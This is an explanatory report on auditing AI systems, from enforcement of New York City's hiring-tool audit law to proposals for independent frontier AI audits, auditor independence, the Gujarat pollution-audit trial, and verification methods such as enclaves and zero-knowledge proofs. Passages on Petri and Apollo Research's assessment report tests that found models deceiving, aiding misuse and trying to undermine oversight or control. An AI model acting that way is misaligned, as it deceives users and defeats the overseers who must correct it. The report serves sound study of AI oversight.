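DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Few job seekers would have known what to complain about anyway, since they can't see how an employer uses its software.

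DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. DCWP had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had published audits. Both reviews therefore left out companies that had posted nothing, so the possible violations came from the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply.

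Six months earlier, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that there had been few complaints, but the test calls suggest that this was weak evidence of compliance.

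In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to search for violations beyond complaints or to investigate all of the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account shows that the city rejected searching beyond complaints, the change most likely to reach employers that disclose nothing.

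*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months under Sam Levine, who became DCWP commissioner in 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also given the agency more money and staff that year, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though much of the agency's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. That could include Local Law 144, but more staff will not help the agency identify employers that disclose nothing unless it also starts looking for them.

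### Whether the fine outweighs the price of an audit

Most audit firms don't publish their prices. One vendor, AI Audits USA, lists a starting price of about $1,500 to $2,000 for a single tool, and another, SOMA, advertises an audit for $9,000. These figures come from sales pages, so they give only a rough idea of the market. Even the higher price is far below the €193,000 or more that CEPS estimated for setting up a quality management system under the EU's AI Act.

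The table shows how likely a fine would have to be, in any one year, for an audit to cost less than the expected fine.

| Fine | Total | Chance needed, $2,000 audit | Chance needed, $9,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days at $500 | $15,000 | 13% | 60% |
| 30 days at $1,500 | $45,000 | 4.4% | 20% |
| A year at $500 | $182,500 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| A year at $1,500 | $547,500 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The fines are large enough on paper to deter violations, and they could be far larger if they apply per applicant rather than per audit, which one auditor told Groves and colleagues was unclear. In practice, the chance of a fine has been very small. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025, and the Comptroller found that such actions were rare. If one in a thousand employers that published no audit were fined the maximum for a full year, the average fine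 per employer would be about $550, less than the price of the cheapest audit. As in the model of repeated checking, a penalty has little effect if nobody detects the violation.

Price is the least convincing explanation for why so few employers have posted audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and any of them could easily afford a $9,000 audit. The possible cost of a lawsuit is a better explanation, but it matters mainly to employers that expect a bad result.

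The legal definition probably explains more of the missing audits than weak enforcement does. It gives employers a lawful way to avoid an audit at almost no cost, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said they were exempt. Weak enforcement makes the exemption easier to use because nobody checks these claims, and it better explains the faults in the audits that employers did post. Stricter enforcement under Levine could help show how much each factor matters. If many employers publish audits after a few fines, they were probably ignoring a duty they knew they had. If they instead give the software's score slightly less weight than the interview, the city will have to change the definition.

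## A proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies

The audits required by New York's law cover one hiring tool at a time and measure little more than selection rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes much broader audits. Outside experts would regularly examine the companies that build the most capable AI models and see confidential information that customers never get. The travel agency's review detector probably runs on one of these models, so the agency would benefit without checking the model itself.

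### What auditors would examine

The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A company counts as "frontier" if its general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

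Auditors would examine the whole company because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while a model that only its staff use has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the public service may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

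The economic argument for audits is that AI is a market for lemons, in which careful developers lose out to careless ones that make the same claims and charge less. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to reverse this by helping careful companies win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. They admit that this works less well for companies that sell almost nothing yet, such as Safe Superintelligence. It also works only if auditors can tell careful developers from careless ones.

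### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are loose estimates, which they give "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
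| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, test logs, safety documents, records of computing use, staff in several departments | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
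| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is for convincing a very suspicious party, as in a safety agreement between the United States and China.

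An AAL-1 audit can find glaring gaps but would miss a company whose documents describe procedures that its staff don't follow. AAL-2 is the first level designed to catch negligence and selective reporting of test results, so it is probably the first that does much about adverse selection. Suppose half of developers are careless and every careful one passes. If AAL-1 catches 40% of the careless ones, a developer that passes has a 62.5% chance of being careful. If AAL-2 catches 80%, the chance is 83%. (The catch rates are invented, since nobody has measured them.)

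Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

### One audit in place of many checks

Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and 10,000 firms rely on it, which comes to $50 per firm. If each firm instead spent $2,000 on its own tests, together they would spend $20 million, 40 times the cost of the audit, and would still see only what the developer lets its customers see. With the audit, each firm's checking cost k falls to the time it takes to read the auditor's conclusions, plus $50 if users fund the audit.

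The agency gains more from the audit than a bank would, because a bank can afford its own experts. But the audit covers only the underlying model, so the agency would still have to check whether the review detector built on it can recognise fake reviews.

A cheap and useful audit may still go unfunded. Suppose the findings are worth $200 to each of the 10,000 firms, or $2 million in total. If the auditor publishes them, firms that paid nothing can read them too. Each firm therefore saves $50 by not contributing, unless its $50 decides whether the audit takes place, which is very unlikely among 10,000 firms. If every firm declines to pay for this reason, which economists call free-riding, there is no audit.

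Selling the findings only to subscribers would help somewhat, but it would exclude firms that value the findings at less than $50, even though letting those firms read them would cost nothing.

The developer can solve the problem more easily because it already collects money from every customer. It can buy the audit and raise its yearly price by $50. But it will do so only if it expects a good result. Developers can also free-ride on one another, since one company's good audit may raise trust in AI generally. Neither the developer nor its customers have much reason to pay to find harms to other people.

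### Certificates that lapse

An audit describes a company at one moment, but AI systems change often. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed its evaluation last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's management and security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would continuously track the public service's behaviour.

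Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed the change. Aviation authorities apply a similar principle when an approved organisation changes its activities.

Repeating the audit after each material change raises its yearly cost above $50 per firm. If a developer makes six material changes a year and each requires a full audit, the yearly bill is $3 million, or $300 per firm. If five of the six audits cover only what changed and cost a fifth as much, the bill is $1 million, or $100 per firm.

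The harder problem is deciding which changes are material, and there is no consensus on this yet. A certificate can stay valid after the audit's findings no longer hold if the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low makes certificates lapse so often that users ignore them. A developer might also delay fixing a safety problem because the fix would void its certificate, so a sensible rule would allow urgent fixes immediately and review them afterwards.

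### Who should pay the auditor

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves fund most outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment must not depend on the result, but they don't think this rule is enough. An auditor may still fear losing the next contract, or access to the next model, if its report is unfavourable.

In financial auditing, a client often counts as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. An auditor with clients of equal size would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There are few frontier AI developers, so an auditor that specialised in them would struggle to comply unless it also did other work.

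Appendix G of the proposal lists other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors, and the whole industry through a levy. Brundage and colleagues find insurers and regulators especially promising. An insurer loses money if an audit is too lenient. If the insurer covers up to $50 million of damage, a $500,000 audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a full payout by one percentage point. But the insurer's loss stops at $50 million, so it has no financial reason to look for ways the damage could be larger, which makes insurance better suited to everyday failures than to catastrophes.

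A levy would prevent free-riding because no company could opt out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a voluntary version, in which frontier companies pool money in a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the first capital. Auditors would then depend for funding on the industry as a whole rather than on the company they were examining, but an industry body might prefer lenient auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators.

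Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these in particular, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

### A trial with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules already included several safeguards. For example, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

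The safeguards didn't work. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors evidently didn't take them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system changed four things:

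- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover honest work. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 on average.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
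- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system had reported pollution an average of 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). The reform raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap.

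The plants then polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The higher fee alone doesn't explain it either, because the fee rose by only about 21,000 rupees per audit, while honest work cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

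### How far the trial transfers to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, but the conflict of interest is the same in AI. The trial shows that licensing auditors and threatening to punish them may achieve little as long as the audited company chooses and pays them, yet many proposals for AI rely on licences.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A capability test is nearly as repeatable if a second auditor can run it on the same version of the model, and Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating tests to inspect auditors. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, so accuracy pay based on such judgements would reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

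Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. Only a handful of specialised organisations can audit AI. One is best at testing for deception and another at testing for biological risks, so a random draw could easily assign the wrong one.

The plants also cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, and it often imposed penalties when it had evidence. AI companies face few substantive safety standards that an auditor could find them violating, so more truthful audits would probably change their behaviour less than they changed the plants', unless customers or insurers reacted.

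The cost of a similar scheme would not be a serious obstacle. One AAL-2 audit a year at each of the 13 companies in the transparency index would cost at least $13 million, and repeating 20% of the work would add $2.6 million. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cover this if the companies' combined revenue were about $16 billion.

### The first standard for evaluators

The first published standard for such work is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the findings. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and be free to choose its own methods.

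Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff also work for the company being evaluated, but not whether they recently left it or are negotiating a job there. When the nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic in 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "no" about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor had.

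These examples show that the checklist misses relevant conflicts, not that any finding was biased. Most of the gaps would be easy to close. Future access is harder, because a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. Disclosure can't fix that, but a law guaranteeing access could, as could having an outside body assign evaluators, as in Gujarat.

Evaluators also face political distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to catastrophic risks from AI. Even a financially independent auditor can fail to convince people who suspect its motives. Brundage and colleagues also have a stake, since several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or sell insurance for them.

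### Audits in 2026

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. In May 2026, METR published a risk report evaluating OpenAI. Its assessment of Anthropic followed in November, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

In September, the heads of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies. They also asked that each company admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

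OpenAI announced the first phase of its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The public terms of two of them show how much these arrangements vary:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, in training, testing and internal use | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
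| Place | Within OpenAI, a team of six | On site at OpenAI |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This lets readers tell whether an audit that found no problems was thorough or restricted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out what its staff will examine and what it expects to publish.

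Apollo's project lasts as long as an AAL-2 audit and goes deep, but it covers only one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit covers company practices more broadly. Transluce's project is closer to AAL-1 in length. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did it voluntarily. This is also a weakness, because OpenAI can stop the audits.

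Goodfire, one of the four assessors, is an example of the problem of competitors. It is now assessing OpenAI, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic bought a stake in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Proposals to make audits mandatory

Voluntary audits leave careful companies with a cost that their rivals can avoid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at all frontier companies, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The criticism has some basis, since audit fees, like other fixed compliance costs, burden small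 companies most. A law that exempts small companies, as California's SB 53 largely does, would avoid most of this problem.

Another approach is to license private verifiers. As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to take part without a mandate, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Gujarat's regulator could withdraw auditors' licences too, but auditors still falsified readings. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for shallow audits would make nearly everyone else worse off.

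Illinois already has a law that requires independent audits, and other governments are considering them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals in state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans, and warns that tests that measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, but lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) is more reserved, supporting outside assessments "where appropriate", which would leave the decision with the companies.

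Insurance could push AI companies to get audited without a mandate. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. If the travel agency saved $100 a year on its premium this way, it would be willing to pay $50 more for an audited model. But the agency must know whether its policy covers AI at all, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for these exclusions quickly.

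### Objections to frontier audits

The cost of audits could drive out small developers. An AAL-1 audit would add 3% to 6% to the cost of a model that took $10 million to build, and repeated audits would add more. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up on a product. They reply that the effort should depend on the risk, and that automation should make audits cheaper over time. The same audit would add at most 0.06% to the cost of a $1 billion model, so cost is a weak objection for the companies that the proposal mainly targets.

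There may not be enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. If an AAL-2 audit takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot did, it uses two person-years. Auditing 13 companies twice a year would then take 52 person-years, about a sixth of the yearly work of a field of 300 people. Continuous AAL-3 audits would need far more people. The proposal calls for recruiting academics, accounting firms and security testers, and for having specialists work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit.

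Stricter independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse, because many of the people who understand these systems have recently worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company. This is a reasonable compromise for a few years, though a small team of recent employees could still greatly influence a report.

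Companies also worry about secrecy. An auditor who works for several of them could leak one company's methods to another, and stolen model weights could be dangerous. But companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, often in closed rooms or on monitored computers. OpenAI's pilot uses a secure environment on the company's premises. Newer technical methods could let auditors run tests without seeing the secrets.

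Secrecy also limits what users learn. Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes similar guidance from the Canadian AI safety institute, which recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards.

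The remaining objection is that audits could give false comfort. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. An AI company that wanted to deceive its customers could pass an AAL-1 audit, and the certificate would make the deception more convincing.

Brundage and colleagues answer that each report should state its assurance level and what it could not detect, and that an oversight body should inspect the auditors. An insurer would read such a statement carefully, but the travel agency would probably notice only the word "audited". The proposal acknowledges that AAL-1 is too limited to count as an audit by some other professions' standards. Reserving the word for AAL-2 and above would make the misunderstanding less likely at no cost.

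## Technical ways to make checks cheaper

Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, and want methods that let auditors test a model without seeing a company's secrets. Researchers have since built several of these methods and measured what some cost. Most of them address the expense of the many test items that a precise test needs.

### What a test costs

Suppose the travel agency tries a review detector on 100 reviews whose origin it knows, and the program gets 90 right. Another 100 reviews would probably give a slightly different count. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

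**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. Here it is 3 percentage points. The true accuracy is likely to lie within two standard errors of the result, so between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 reviews the standard error falls to about 0.95 points, which means that ten times the work makes the result only about three times as precise. Comparing products takes even more. To have an 80% chance of telling a 92% detector from a 90% one, the agency would need about 3,200 reviews for each.

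Rare failures take the most testing to rule out. If a product fails each trial with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs that chance to be below 5%, which takes about 3/f, or 30,000, trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

For a program that answers short questions, 30,000 trials may be affordable. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, cost more to test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs. The last column of the table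 multiplies the cost per task by 30,000.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per agent | Highest cost per agent | Median cost per task | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 | $97,800 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 | $27,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 | $25,500 |
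| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 | $13,200 |

These are 2025 prices for models that newer ones have overtaken. The cheaper tests are also imprecise. A score of 90% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and the leaderboard mostly ran each agent only once.

### Shorter tests and shared work

A test task that nearly every agent solves hardly helps to separate good agents from bad ones. Statisticians measure the information in a pass-or-fail task as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This value peaks at 0.25, when half of agents pass, and is only about 0.01 when 99% do.

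Ndzomga therefore keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, which would bring the $163 test down to between $49 and $91 if the remaining tasks cost about as much as the removed ones. The shorter tests still rank agents well. When new agents ran on different software from the earlier ones, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but it was much worse at predicting their scores.

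A ranking is enough for users who have already decided to adopt a product, but those still deciding whether to adopt one need to know how often it fails, which the shorter test estimates poorly. The method is also a bad fit for many safety tests. If models pass every task 99.9% of the time, no task falls in the middle band and the filter removes them all.

An auditor can also leave most of the testing to the developer and repeat only a sample, much as engineers repeated a fifth of the pollution readings in Gujarat. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out how small the sample can be. In the simplest version, the auditor chooses the test items, the developer reports its result on each, and the auditor repeats some of them at random. To overstate its accuracy by a margin g, the developer has to lie about at least a share g of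 the items. If g is 1%, 300 random repeats catch at least one lie 95% of the time. The developer has to run about 10,000 items to measure its accuracy that precisely, because the developer's work grows with 1/g², while the auditor's grows only with 1/g.

These are theoretical limits, not measured costs. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 items if they come from real use, and trust that the model stays the same throughout. The two sides must also grade answers alike. If their grades differ by κ on average, the usable margin shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With a margin of 5 points and a disagreement of 2, only 1 point is left, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many repeats. Disagreement of that size is plausible when judging whether an answer is harmful.

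### AI systems that test other models

AI can also take over the tester's job. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a researcher's description of a situation, such as an employee asking a model to hide a mistake. An AI agent then plays the users and the tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and Petri scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic estimates that testing each idea takes minutes of hands-on work, in addition to the computing. In its first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 leading models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

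Petri is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a model behaved well once in each of 111 situations, its failure rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence. Even that limit assumes the situations are a random sample of real use, but researchers wrote them. Running each one 270 times would produce about 30,000 conversations, but they would not be independent trials because they would repeat the same 111 situations.

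The user of such a test has to trust the AI that conducts and grades it. A grader might be lenient towards models from its own maker, which is plausible given Finke and Casper's findings on how models discuss their makers' controversies. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was testing its own products with its own tool. In May 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). That makes the tool more independent, but a company that runs it on its own model still decides which results to publish.

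### Testing inside protected hardware

Even when a test is cheaper, the auditor and developer must decide where to run it. If the auditor sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer gives the auditor the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable secret.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer that makes this choice unnecessary. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so not even the machine's owner can read it. The chip also uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of the software running inside, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

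Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype audit on this basis:

1. The auditor and the developer check the enclave's signature to make sure it is running the software they agreed on.
2. The auditor uploads the test and the developer uploads the model, both encrypted.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.
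4. When customers use the model later, it runs in an enclave that compares its hash with the log and signs each answer.

The first three steps verify that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The fourth verifies that a customer is using that same model. In an ordinary audit, a company could pass with one model and sell another. If the travel agency's supplier took part, the agency's software could make the comparison automatically, and the checking cost k for this one claim would be close to zero.

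The prototype was expensive because its enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion weights, also called parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a GPU.)

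Newer chips have removed most of that cost. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with software as it usually ships. At 3%, a $163 test would cost about $5 more. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but the Zurich result makes their speed figures believable. They did not test whether the enclaves were secure.

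### A double-blind test of a Google model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let outsiders run a double-blind test on one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One set of questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and another came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI, an auditing institute where Brundage works, handled the AILuminate questions and judged the answers. A pilot in 2024 had used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and a sample of five questions.

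The main difficulty was that each side runs its own programs in the enclave, and these could be written to leak the other side's secrets. So each side reads the other's code before approving it. A company can black out the passages it wants to keep secret, but the system checks that these passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google could not meet this condition in the pilot. Rewriting its software to use only approved operations would have taken too much engineering, so part of the code was neither readable nor restricted. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud computers, and its own service checked the enclave's signature. The auditors therefore still had to trust Google a good deal, although the procedure was meant to make that unnecessary. An independent service for checking signatures would solve part of the problem,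 but the unreadable code looks harder to fix.

Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, but they did not measure it themselves. They say the bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Much of that work may only need to be done once if later tests can reuse the same contracts and software, but a small auditor testing a company for the first time would still have to do it.

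Everyone must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone with a leaked factory key could forge signatures. Researchers have broken the protection of several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that users can decide which signature to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but breaking any one of the chips could then expose the secrets.

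### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the model's parameters. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) presented the first practical system for proving a model's test results, for small and medium-sized models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for larger language models:

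1. The auditor decides what to measure, for example how well the model refuses harmful requests, and which scores count as a pass.
2. The developer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test items and send them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed parameters produce the reported score.
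5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

Checking can be much faster than running the model because most of a language model's work is adding up long lists of products. The sumcheck protocol proves a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that must fit its previous reply. A developer that starts from a false sum will almost certainly contradict itself before the end. For steps that are not sums, the developer proves that each value it used appears in an agreed table.

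The developer's side is far slower. The table combines results from Liang and colleagues, *zkComposer* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The hardware differs from row to row.

| Parameters in the model | Proof system | What it proves | Time to compute the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
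| About 0.1 billion | zkGPT | 64 tokens | 148 seconds |
| 1.1–1.5 billion | zkLLMPoT | 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| 7 billion | zkLLM | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| 13 billion | zkLLMPoT | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| 13 billion | zkLLM | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |

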